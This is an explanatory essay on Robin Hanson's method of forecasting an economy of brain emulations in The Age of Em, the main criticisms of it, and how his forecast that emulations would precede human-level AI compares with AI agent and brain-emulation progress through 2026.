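# Predicting a society changed by one technology with standard social science: the emulation economy and AI agents

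## The method: assume one technology and keep social science unchanged

The emulation economy is a hypothetical future economy in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the paid work. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sketched it in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls the copies "ems", short for brain emulations. He asks the questions about them that a social scientist might ask about any foreign country, such as what people earn, where they live, whom they trust and who governs. His method is to assume one new technology, hold current social science fixed, and derive the consequences in as much detail as the theories allow.

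The results are conditional forecasts, which are claims about what would happen if a stated scenario came true. Hanson's scenario assumes that cheap ems will be the next great change in the economy, and so far events have gone against that premise. Language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, began doing office work before anyone had emulated a human brain. Hanson still presents the scenario, for example in the recorded talk *The Age of EM* (2026). AI agents, which are programs built on trained models that carry out tasks over many steps, are like ems in that whoever holds the software can run many copies of it. Some of Hanson's conclusions may therefore hold even if the premise is wrong, depending on which assumptions each one relies on.

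### What an em is

An em is a software emulation of one particular human brain that behaves as the original person would. According to Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, making one would require plenty of fast parallel computing, a way to scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell responds to incoming signals, both in the signals it sends and in its internal changes. Engineers would fit the scan to the cell models, connect them as in the original brain, and run the result. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks. Answering John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared this to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can study the old program and write a new one that does the same job, or can write an emulator that imitates the old machine and run the old program on it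 unchanged.

Hanson sets aside whether an em would be conscious, since it would act as if it were. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, doubts that Hanson stays neutral. Caplan wrote at Econlib (2016) that a true agnostic would have given about half the book to the lives of biological humans, and that Hanson gave them something like 2%.

The analysis relies on three properties of ems, the most important of which is that they can be copied. Anyone with blank hardware and access to an em can make a second one with the same memories and habits, and the two diverge only as their experiences differ. A human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but a firm can train one em lawyer and copy it.

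Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that an em's cost rises in proportion to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. An em running ten times faster therefore costs ten times as much per hour but about the same per thought. A "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed.

An em needs no body. It can work in a virtual office, operate a machine remotely, or travel down a communication line as data. An em that wants a body can have one matched to its speed. In 1994 Hanson calculated that a 7-millimetre-tall body would suit a mind running about 260 times faster than ours.

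One example shows how Hanson gets from such properties to claims about society. People react in about a tenth of a second, so an em running at *s* times human speed reacts in 0.1/*s* seconds. Two ems in a shared virtual room will notice no lag if a signal can make the round trip between them within that time. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so the ems can be up to 15,000/*s* kilometres apart. For a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, the limit is 15 kilometres, the figure in Hanson's book. For an em 16 million times faster than a person, it is about one metre, the figure in his 2012 talk. He concludes that fast ems will crowd into city centres. That conclusion relies on physics for the distances and on economics for the premise that ems gain something by working close to one another.

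### Hanson's procedure

Hanson told his 2012 audience that he would apply standard economics directly and try not to be contrarian or original. The book also applies standard theory from many other fields. He uses each theory as a clue about which features of a society go together, and fits the clues into one consistent picture. He assumes whichever option looks most likely, and when several look about equally likely, he tends to choose the one that is easiest to analyse.

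This method is unusual among professional futurists. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (aleph.se) that scenario planners usually write several contrasting stories, partly because a single forecast is almost sure to be wrong. A single detailed story also invites the conjunction fallacy, because each added detail makes it more convincing but less probable. Hanson accepts this and puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he argues that a worked example can still guide people whose future turns out to be similar.

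He also tries to describe what would happen and leave aside what should. Caplan, at Econlib, quotes the book's statement that it will "focus first on expectations, rather than on hopes or fears". Hanson's reason is that it is hard to decide how to change the future without some idea of what would happen if nobody tried to change it. He knows that this breaks a taboo, because it means assuming that society fails to prevent things many people would hate, such as humans losing the ability to earn a wage. He told Paula Klein in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that he was describing the em world, not advocating for it.

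Hanson describes the period after the transition, once ems are common and people have stopped being surprised by them. This choice makes sense because economists have good tools for predicting where an adjustment ends up and much poorer ones for predicting its path. But it leaves out the transition itself, when parliaments would decide whether to ban copying. The settled period might also be short. Hanson guesses that the whole em era may last only a year or two of calendar time, although a fast em would live through millennia in that time.

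Hanson next assumes strong competition and little regulation. He defends this as the setting where economists predict best and the usual baseline for judging any proposed rule. He does not claim that governments will stay out. He goes further in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, telling David Wright that competition is one of the most robust things anyone can use to predict strange societies. But in *Social Science Critics*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that the political scientist Henry Farrell would rather think about such a world in terms of sprawling hierarchies of exploitation than markets.

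The last assumption is that minds are closed units. An employer can choose whether to run an em and can make a limited set of tweaks, but cannot merge two ems, remove the part of one that handles music, or redesign the whole mind. The analysis cannot continue without this assumption. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the era would be over once people could merge or split minds, and that he found it particularly hard to see past that point.

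Critics attacked this assumption more than most. Rafal Smigrodzki, quoted on Overcoming Bias, asked why ems would leave their minds alone when they had detailed knowledge of them and millions of copies to experiment on. J. Storrs Hall pointed out that today's social science studies would all still apply only in this version of the scenario. Hanson replies that the brain is a huge legacy system which evolution never made easy to modify, so useful redesign should come slowly. His argument has merit whether or not the assumption is convenient for him. But it is very convenient, because much of the book's detail about friendship, religion and love depends on it.

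### Why he chose ems

The 1994 essay opens by complaining that forecasts tend to become foggy. We may be confident that people will settle space one day, but so much else could happen first that nobody can say what it will mean for an ordinary person. Hanson thought that ems were an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog". He supposed that computers would match the brain's power before anyone knew how to write an intelligent program. Investors would then have a reason to pay for making ems as soon as ems became productive workers, and the consequences of copying them would follow whatever had happened in the preceding decades. The minds inside the machines would also be familiar, because nobody would understand the brain well enough to redesign it. That familiarity gives forecasters a starting point they would not have for a world run by artificial intelligence designed from scratch.

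This argument concerns how easily the scenario can be analysed, which is separate from how likely it is. Hanson also thought it rather likely. Sandberg expected readers to make a related complaint, which he traces to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, that "if-then" work assumes something outrageous and then spends scarce intellectual effort on what follows. By 2016 Hanson had a more modest defence. He told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books of scenarios, then any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one of them, and other authors can apply the same theories to other technologies.

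### The risk of holding theory fixed

In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed a way to score forecasts about a world that may never exist. Critics should accept his premise, judge how well each forecast agrees with simple, widely accepted theory, and then rank him against tenured social scientists given the same assignment. Caplan replied at Econlib (2016) that he would put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy, because everything depends on which people firms choose to copy and no standard theory covers that.

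A deeper limitation is that the test measures how closely a forecast follows existing theory. A forecast could pass perfectly and still be wrong if that theory stops working in the new world.

Economists have a well-known version of this worry, the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the statistical models that economists then used to compare government policies. He wrote such a model as

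y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* stands for policy and other outside forces, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, the analyst changes *x* and keeps F and θ as they were. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise people's decisions, and that people decide partly on the basis of what they expect *x* to be. Change the policy and the decisions change too, so the old estimates no longer apply.

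Consumer spending was one of his examples. Suppose households spend 90% of whatever income they regard as lasting and ignore windfalls. In years when half the variation in income is lasting and half is temporary, an economist who compares spending with income will find that an extra dollar raises spending by 45 cents. If the government then announces a permanent tax cut, households treat all of it as lasting income and spend 90 cents of each dollar, twice the economist's estimate, even though they still follow the same rule. The famous case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, until people came to expect the inflation and built it into their wage demands.

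Lucas observed that forecasters of his day did well over short periods by constantly re-estimating their equations and neglecting data from before 1947. He argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict what happens under new rules. By the same reasoning, the success of a sociological finding in present-day America is little evidence that it would hold among ems. Predicting em society is harder still, because Lucas imagined the same people under a new policy, whereas the em scenario changes who the people are, how they reproduce, how long they live and what their labour costs, all at once. Present-day writers on AI face the same problem. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analyses AI as a "normal technology", grants in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is useful unless or until a discontinuity comes.

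Hanson replies to such doubts in *Social Science Critics* that the same economic theories already work well for very different nations and for people who lived thousands of years ago. Economists' formal models also describe selfish strategists who never forget anything or make a mistake. Humans are quite unlike that, but we still learn something about humans from these models, so we should be able to learn something about ems too.

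This works for part of social science. After Lucas, economists tried to build models from preferences, technology and resource constraints, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. Hanson stipulates the technology and many of the constraints in his scenario, but he has to borrow the preferences from living humans. The Lucas critique does little to weaken results that barely depend on preferences, but it applies in full to results that are correlations measured on people with one body and one life.

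### Four supports for a derived claim

Hanson's claims rest on four main kinds of support, and the table gives an example of each.

| Support | Example from the em scenario | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copying plus competition | Wages fall towards the running cost (hardware and energy for one copy), because someone makes another copy whenever a copy earns more than that. | An effective worldwide limit on copying |
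| Regularities measured on today's humans | Ems tend to be married and religious, because productive people today tend to be. | Employers copying untypical people, or ems reacting differently to a new kind of life |
| Extrapolation from history | The economy doubles within about a month, because each past era grew far faster than the one before. | Too few past eras, or a cause that no longer operates |
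| Survival of present institutions | Humans live off land and shares, because ems go on respecting property law. | War, confiscation or a new legal order |

The argument from copying and competition is the most robust of these because it assumes little about human nature. A few willing workers are enough if anyone may copy them. Sandberg, who doubts much else in the book, thinks the economic argument about copyable workers holds regardless of the sociology and applies to artificial intelligence as well as to ems.

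Predictions based on regularities measured in humans are much more open to doubt, because Hanson himself says that firms would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan argued at Econlib that employers would choose the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. If so, inferring that ems will do something because humans do it may lead to the wrong conclusion. Hanson replied that most of his details do not depend on personality. His examples included low wages, fast growth, training one worker and copying many, and the heavy use of "spurs", copies made for a task of a few hours and then ended or retired. The list is fair, but nearly everything on it follows from copying, speed and competition, so it does not defend the chapters on marriage and religion against Caplan's objection.

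Extrapolation from history has a different weakness: too few cases. Hanson counts three human eras so far (foraging, farming and industry), which give only two jumps in growth to measure. He calls this evidence weak and supports his estimate with a separate calculation of how quickly factories could reproduce their own mass. Several of his larger claims also have two lines of support, so a claim may still hold if one fails.

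Hanson compares future humans to retirees. Retirees no longer produce anything, but nobody robs or kills them, because doing so would threaten the legal and financial institutions that everyone else relies on. In a favourable review, *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) found the book too cheerful about institutions. He counted about two and a half pages on war. He thought that ems who care about status, clan loyalty and property have plenty to fight over, and that once they fight, someone will build a state with the power to coerce.

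In 2012, Hanson also sorted his conclusions by the technology they depend on. He said some depend only on the future being large and rich. Others depend on robots of any type that factories can make and copy, and he put falling wages and very fast growth in this group. Only the rest depend on emulations of actual people, who remember being human and still gossip and fall in love. The failure of the em premise so far directly affects only this last group.

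### What reviewers thought was new

For decades before the book, people discussing mind uploading mostly asked whether it was possible, when it would come, and whether the copy would really be you. Hanson told Horgan that he was the first, and mostly the only, person to analyse the social consequences carefully. Reviewers who disagreed with him about a lot tended to give him credit for that. Caplan found the reasoning loose and some of the claims insane, but he still thought the book had opened a new genre, "hard social science fiction", a term he believed he got from the economist Alex Tabarrok. Writers of hard science fiction keep their stories consistent with known physics, and Hanson tries to stay consistent with known economics and sociology too. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) notes that Hanson takes up questions that frighten off most academics, but gives them fairly ordinary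 answers from the academic literature.

Musgrave called this "exotic social science", by analogy with the exotic physics that some physicists look for. He read the book as a large bet that what social scientists know about people and institutions is as universal as parts of physics, so that a commodity market in the Klingon Empire would work like one in Babylon. He did not say that Hanson had won the bet. He wanted social scientists to work out which features of human society would appear among any large, complex collection of agents, and which appear only because we are animals that evolved on a sunlit planet.

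## The forecast that emulations would come before AI

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before human-level AI, meaning software that can do nearly any job a person can but isn't a copy of a particular brain. If companies can already rent software that does most office work, investors have little reason to pay for scanning brains, and any ems who came later would enter an economy that had already changed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected ems in about a century and human-level AI only after several centuries.

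### How Hanson estimated the dates

Hanson gave little support for the em date. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes Hanson's key sentence, that sufficient progress seemed plausible "in roughly a century or so". Hanson took the date for AI from an informal survey he ran himself.

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI and, while there, judged how far the field had come. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something worth mentioning. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his part of AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly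 agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met at talks and workshops for the same estimate. He asked them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out the areas that happened to go well.

If a field covers a share *p* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, it has 20 × (1 − *p*)/*p* years left. The table applies this formula to some of the answers listed in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive.

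| Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | 0 |

Hanson concluded that AI was at least a century away, and maybe many centuries. Alexander reports the book's figure as at least 400 years, which is how long it would take to get there at a rate of 5% of the distance every twenty years.

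The answers range from zero to two thousand years, so the forecast depends heavily on which subfields matter. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* points out that a few subfields might reach human level much earlier than the rest, and that people might count the result as general AI anyway. Some necessary subfield may also not have existed yet. Language turned out to matter more than most subfields, because a system that handles language well can also write programs, answer questions and follow instructions. The expert on language gave one of the shortest estimates.

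The calculation also assumes a constant pace. Suppose that a field covered 5% of the distance in its first twenty years and that the amount doubled in each later twenty-year period. It would cover another 10%, then 20%, then 40%, and would finish about 66 years after the survey instead of 380. Most of Hanson's early informants saw no acceleration. But of the five people he asked in 2015 and 2016, three had noticed faster progress in the previous few years, including Henry Kautz, who was talking about language. Their answers began to weaken the case for extrapolating at a constant pace around the time the book came out.

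Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that researchers asked directly for a date predicted human-level AI in thirty or forty years, while answers to Hanson's question about progress implied it was centuries away. One explanation she offered was that his small sample happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

Hanson thought the dates people predict for AI were unreliable. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that people give inconsistent answers when the question changes. In one survey, the dates people gave for most people losing their jobs were about twice as far in the future as the dates they gave for computers being able to do almost everything. He attributed this to people's overconfidence about anything distant and abstract, and he trusted experienced researchers more on how much of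 their own field remained unsolved. He also argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, so a field far from its goal is unlikely to reach it in one jump. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was a large step, but he thought computing had produced steps of that size for seventy years.

Hanson later gave a somewhat earlier date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* His median for human-level AI was roughly 2150. GPT-3, an early large language model, was already well known when he was asked. He was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He also guessed that ems were a bit more likely than language models to be the first machines to reach human level. He recalled that impressive AI demonstrations in 1983 had persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley,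 and said similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. He argued that human minds feel simple to us but are far more complex than introspection can reveal.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander liked the book and accepted much of its economics, but he thought Hanson had applied different standards to the dates for AI and ems. The book acknowledges that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in under fifty years, which is sooner than Hanson's date for ems. Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favour of conversations with a few people he had met. He did not report asking any neuroscientists about ems. According to Alexander, Hanson's sources on ems were a few hopeful articles by futurists who did not work on brains or scanning.

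This objection is strong even if Hanson was right to distrust surveys. If people are overconfident about distant, abstract technologies, a forecast of brain emulation should be overconfident too. To compare AI with ems, Hanson needed surveys of progress for both technologies or surveys of dates for both, but the book had one survey for AI and none for ems.

Alexander then questioned the assumption that AI progress would not speed up, even if it had been slow in the past, since a larger economy would put more money and better tools into AI research. Hanson had already argued in the book that extra research funding usually brings much less than a proportionate gain, citing a 2011 paper by Alston and colleagues. Alexander looked it up and found that it was about how government spending on agricultural research affects crop productivity. That is weak evidence for a claim about computing over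 several centuries, though returns to research may diminish in most fields.

Alexander also argued from the history of engineering that copying biology tends to be harder than finding another way to do the same job. People built cars by working out combustion engines, without first imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. In 2016, programs were beating chess grandmasters while brain modellers were still struggling to simulate a worm with a few hundred neurons. Hanson's case for ems had rested on the opposite intuition, that copying is easier because a programmer can move an old program to a new machine without understanding it. But emulating an old computer requires an exact specification of that computer, and nobody has one for the brain.

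The futurist writer Calum Chace complained more mildly that Hanson was dogmatic in his confidence that emulations would come before AI. In *Chace on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had only judged emulations more likely to come first, which was no more dogmatic than judging the reverse. That is fair, and it means that later events can count for or against his judgement.

### AI agents and brain emulation in late 2026

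The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether AI agents can do paid work by giving them real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and animation. Human reviewers decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. According to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese technology brief, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began in October 2025. The record then rose to 4.17%, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 raised it to 16.1% in July 2026.

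Hanson's warning about demonstrations has less force here than it had against AlphaGo, because the index uses projects that customers had paid people to do and compares the AI's work with what those people delivered. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a later version of the same model also writes software and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Hanson said in 2019 that intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none of them fully general. A single trained model that can do so many jobs is evidence against that view, although in July even the model with the record score fell short of a professional on most of the index's projects.

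Brain emulation has advanced too, but from a much earlier stage. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. The report distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an em would have to retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

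Of the technologies Hanson said emulation needs, computing power is the furthest along. Researchers have run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. Scanning has become much cheaper. Reconstructing a neuron and its connections cost an estimated $16,500 in the original roundworm map, but about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, so even at that price mapping the wiring alone would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

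The models of brain cells are the weakest part. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody can yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its wiring. No method has recorded individual signals from over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and researchers do not know which biological details an emulation must include. Hanson's engineers would not need a theory of thought, but they would need to know how each type of cell responds and changes, which is not known even for small animals.

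In 2026 most of the public excitement about brain emulation concerned flies. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that in March the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, and the simulated fly walked and groomed itself. It could not form memories because the model had no rules for changing its connections, and an em with the same defect could never learn a job. In September, researchers published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the size of that system as about 166,700 neurons. Enthusiasts soon set up virtual flies that played video games.

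Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how those demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. In one, a fly seemed to play a rhythm game, but the demonstration's maker said that he had overtrained it on a single track and that it made little use of what the fly saw. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked much like a real fly, so realistic movement is weak evidence that a model reproduces an animal's brain.

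*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes more careful work now under way, a model shown at a neuroscience conference in November. Researchers linked each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract. When they prompted the digital fly to turn, some of its neurons showed activity similar to that in living flies. This tests the wiring, but a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's.

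### What failed and what is still open

Hanson expected ems to do human office work before other software could. In practice, that forecast has failed. He could argue that neither technology has yet met his standard for the start of the em era, when ems become cheaper than humans for most jobs. But for ems to get there first now, AI progress would have to stall until neuroscience got from a simulated fly that cannot remember to a working copy of a person.

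Part of the reason may be an economic difference that Hanson himself had noticed. In his reply to Chace, he argued that an imperfect emulation would be worth very little. He wrote that a person on recreational drugs is quite a good emulation of the same person sober, yet is much less valuable in most jobs. But an AI program that translates badly or writes only short pieces of code can still find customers. AI companies could sell each stage of their work and spend the revenue on the next, while an em company would have to pay for nearly the whole project before it had anything to sell. This gives AI an advantage even if emulation is no harder scientifically.

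It is still uncertain when machines will do most paid work. Hanson measures progress towards that point by AI's share of income. He observes that far more income goes to human workers than to machines in general, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. AI's share had long been tiny and was rising slowly, which was his main reason for a date as late as 2150. An advantage of this measure is that it counts only what people pay for and ignores impressive demonstrations.

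But AI's share of income can understate how much work AI does. Suppose a firm replaces a translator who earns $60,000 a year with software that costs $600 a year. Wages fall by $60,000 and AI income rises by only $600, though AI does all the translator's work. Hanson himself predicts that competition will push the price of copyable workers down to their running cost. If that happens, AI's share of income might stay low well after people have lost the work, unless cheap software leads customers to buy much more of it. In that case, the fall in labour's share would be a better warning.

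Forecasts made since language models improved disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that AI models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day and that many experts have moved their forecasts earlier, but it also gives reasons AGI could still take a long time. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. He treats the spread of that ability through the economy as a separate and slower process.

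Economists expect smaller effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists run from October 2025 to February 2026, before most of the year's gains on the Remote Labor Index. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress. Even with rapid progress, they predicted that the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall. If they are right, most people who work today would still have jobs in 2050, and Hanson's 2150 might still be plausible.

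Hanson's position changed little after ChatGPT. In a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he expected an AI-dominated economy in the next few centuries, perhaps made up of ems or of something more alien. He described the alarm over chatbots as the latest in a series of panics about automation that had occurred about every three decades since the 1930s. In an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he also discussed reaching full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years, earlier than his median.

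### What a missed premise says about the rest

Hanson's claims about em society describe what would happen if emulations came before AI, so AI coming first would not make them wrong. No em society has existed, so no event so far has directly contradicted his claims by showing that em wages would stay high or that ems would refuse to form clans.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he presented the book as expert analysis of what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change. He called the likelihood of that an auxiliary topic, on which he claimed less expertise. This division is normal, since an economist can work out what a tax would do without being able to predict whether parliament will pass it.

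All the same, the same person chose the premise and derived the consequences, and we have less reason to trust his judgement on the second task if it failed on the first. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much less. Let S be the claim that the em analysis is sound, in the sense that most of its conclusions would come true in a world of ems. Let M be the miss over the order of arrival. Then

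P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) / [ P(M | S) × P(S) + P(M | not S) × P(not S) ]

As an illustration, suppose the analysis has a 0.5 probability of being sound. Suppose also that the author of an unsound analysis would wrongly predict which technology would come first with probability 0.8, and the author of a sound one with probability 0.6, because any social scientist would find engineering dates hard to predict. After the wrong prediction, the probability that the analysis is sound falls to 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, so readers should trust the book slightly less than before.

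Now suppose that a sound analysis of em society requires much the same understanding of minds and technology as a correct guess about which comes first. Someone with that understanding would seldom guess wrong, say with probability 0.2. The probability that the analysis is sound then falls from 0.5 to 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. If the two tasks had nothing in common, a wrong guess would be equally likely whether or not the analysis was sound, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

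There are reasons to adjust the numbers in both directions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly all forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous eighteen months, so a miss reveals less about any one of them. Hanson's later estimate also gave ems only a modest advantage, and someone who calls an event slightly more likely than not should expect to be wrong almost half the time. But he knew of surveys with earlier dates and gave reasons for rejecting them. His mistake was partly one of method, and other parts of the book also use a few convenient studies to support large conclusions.

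Different claims in the book need different likelihoods. The claim that copying workers lowers their wages uses hardly any of the reasoning behind the dates, so the first pair of likelihoods, or a pair even closer together, seems about right for it. Claims about what ems would be like inside need a different pair because they share a premise with the dates.

### The premise that minds are too complex to design

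Hanson believes that a mind is a large collection of specialised parts that evolution accumulated, with no simple principle behind them. He therefore expects AI to take centuries, since programmers would have to build the parts one by one. He expects ems sooner because scanning a brain would copy all the parts at once, without anyone having to understand them.

Hanson's assumption that minds are closed units rests on the same belief. If the assumption is wrong, employers could redesign ems, and findings about living people might no longer apply to ems.

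Language models have shown that this argument was partly right. Nobody designed their abilities piece by piece. Engineers choose the structure of an artificial network and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. The result is as hard to understand as Hanson would expect of a capable mind. But he was wrong to conclude that people who cannot design a mind must copy one. He gave too little weight to the possibility of finding one by automated trial and error.

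That gap matters inside the em scenario too. A firm with a working em could make thousands of copies, alter each slightly, keep the ones that performed best and repeat, without any theory of why the changes helped. Alexander made this point, noting that researchers could run large randomised trials on copies and restore any that went wrong from a backup. A commenter on Hanson's reply to him added an economic motive, since whoever improved one em by 10% could license the improvement to a whole industry. Some of the tools may already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer software for simulating brains includes automatic differentiation, which calculates how a small change to any setting would alter the output and which training procedures for artificial networks depend on.

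Hanson replied to Alexander that evolution kept our habits and mental parts because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again. He noted, for example, that rest breaks make workers more productive whether or not they are keen on the job. Repairing and repurposing is a reasonable guess about the first changes employers would try. The success of language models, however, makes Hanson's assumption of closed minds less safe than it seemed in 2016, which somewhat weakens every forecast that relies on ems staying human. It does not prove that ems would soon become unrecognisable, because an adult brain may be much harder to improve by small random changes than a network that engineers train from the beginning.

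### At least 30% and at least 10%

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander quotes Hanson as expecting at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without those assumptions. Alexander thought these estimates showed that Hanson wasn't openly overconfident, but he found them odd in a book detailed enough to include two pages on how people of the future might swear.

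Put together, the two figures say something about how likely Hanson thought his scenario was. Let *a* be the probability of the key assumptions and *u* the chance that the analysis is useful if they are false. Taking both figures as exact, which he did not, gives

0.10 = 0.30 × *a* + *u* × (1 − *a*)

If the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, *u* is zero and *a* is one third. If it still has a 5% chance of being useful when they fail, *a* is 0.2. Hanson's key assumptions include strong competition and minds that resist redesign, as well as the early arrival of ems. He could therefore consistently think that ems would probably come first and still give all the assumptions together no more than a one-third chance of holding. The figures fit an exploration of one serious possibility better than a prediction of what will happen.

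Because the forecast order of arrival no longer holds, *a* is close to zero and the unconditional figure falls to roughly *u*. The old 10% holds only if the analysis is useful at least that often in a world without ems, for example because it applies to AI agents. The failed forecast does not directly refute the 30% figure, but that figure should fall somewhat for the reasons in the Bayes example.

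Both figures would be hard to check even in a world full of ems, because Hanson does not say how much help counts as useful, or whether "situations" means whole possible futures or particular circumstances within one. A fair test would also compare the book with an introductory economics textbook. If the textbook would have led a reader to expect low wages for copyable workers, the book deserves credit only for what it adds. One could list decisions that people in such a world would face and check whether readers of the book made better ones than readers of the textbook. Without some standard of this kind, judges could disagree about whether the analysis was useful in most futures or in almost none.

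### One scenario among many

Hanson's broader reply is that analysts can work out the consequences of many scenarios and don't have to choose a single future. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that futurists should divide their effort among scenarios roughly in proportion to how likely they are, with extra weight for those with extreme consequences. He had already argued that a scenario with a 1% chance deserves one book in a hundred.

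Hanson's rule that effort should be proportional to likelihood is a convincing defence of having written *The Age of Em*. A detailed study of an event that never happens can be worth the effort, much as a city may be right to plan for a flood that does not come. The rule is a less convincing defence of giving the em scenario the same attention today. Applying it requires an estimate of how likely the scenario is, a question Hanson called auxiliary, and by that rule the scenario should get much less attention now than in 2016. The rule also depends on other people writing the other ninety-nine books, about other scenarios, and few have tried.

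Hanson proposed to repeat his analysis of emulations for AI that grows out of steadily accumulating ordinary software tools. The proposal, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, is dated May 2015 and planned for three years of work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, sponsored the project, which had a budget of $264,525 for 2016 to 2019. Hanson wrote that he knew of nobody else inclined to do such work.

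He planned to assume that human-level AI would have costs and benefits distributed like those of past software, and that no single company or government would dominate. In the first year he would collect models of what it costs to write, test and adapt programs, and of how much engineers' productivity varies. In the second he would apply those models to AI close to human level, and in the third he would prepare the results for a wider audience, possibly as a book. He also expected to say more about the transition than he had for ems. Software below human level is already worth money, so it should spread gradually and produce evidence along the way, whereas near-emulations would earn little until the technology suddenly worked.

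This second scenario was closer to what happened, since companies improved and sold AI in stages. But Hanson's proposal listed three routes to human-level AI (emulation, accumulated tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds), and language models do not fit neatly into any of them. One trained network now does jobs that used to need many separately written programs, which looks like a breakthrough, yet these models have improved gradually over many releases. A forecaster who relied on the cost of writing code would also have missed how much of the money now goes to the computing needed to train the models and run the copies.

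## How earlier long-range forecasts fared

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes at Slate Star Codex, Hanson argues that people can forecast the distant future and have done so before. He notes that battery and solar cell costs fall along predictable curves, and that a team scored a thousand published technology forecasts and found them better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. He also cites a 1967 book about the year 2000, an engineer's predictions from 1900, and a software project he worked on, which he thinks anticipated much of the World Wide Web.

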